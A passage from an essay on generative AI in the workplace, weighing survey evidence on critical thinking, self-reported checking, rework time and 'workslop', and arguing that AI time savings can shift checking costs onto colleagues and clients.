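*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

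This fits the evidence on automation bias, but the researchers did not test whether anyone's work was correct. People who trust AI may use it for easier tasks that need less thought. A confident expert may also look for errors and find none, and an anxious beginner may think hard but still miss every error. Microsoft sells AI tools, but a finding that its customers may think less is not good publicity for the company.

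A more basic problem with self-reports of checking is that reviewers don't know what they missed. Suppose two people each review a report with ten errors. One opens the sources and finds eight, and the other only reads the text and finds two. Both can honestly say that they checked the report and corrected every error they found. The careful reviewer may even give the AI a lower rating because she has seen more of its mistakes, in which case survey results would link careful checking to worse software.

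People can also misjudge time, as Manchester's police officers did with Draft One. An employer would learn more about whether its staff check properly by planting a few errors in the reports than by sending out another questionnaire.

### Who spends the time

Trattner reports that in a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, rework took up nearly 40 per cent of the time that AI saved. At that rate, an employee who saves ten hours still gains about six. The result is less reassuring if someone else has to do the rework.

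In 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers asked 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is not. The employees estimated that each piece took them nearly two hours to deal with. They had to judge whether a colleague had used AI, and may have counted some ordinary bad work as AI-generated. Experienced police supervisors could not tell which reports AI had helped to write, so office workers may not be reliable judges either.

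Trattner points out that office workers often have to check something they had no part in writing, so they must work out what it should say before they can judge it. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that many companies have dismissed the experienced staff who could do this and now hire them back as contractors, often at a higher rate. She also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's model lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading.

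The consultancy in the bed-alarm example might save ten hours by drafting with AI and sending the report out after a quick read. If six managers at the hospital then spend two hours each working out which claims they can trust, their checking takes twelve hours, two more than the consultancy saved. The consultancy could still truthfully report a saving of ten hours in a survey, because its own staff didn't do that checking.
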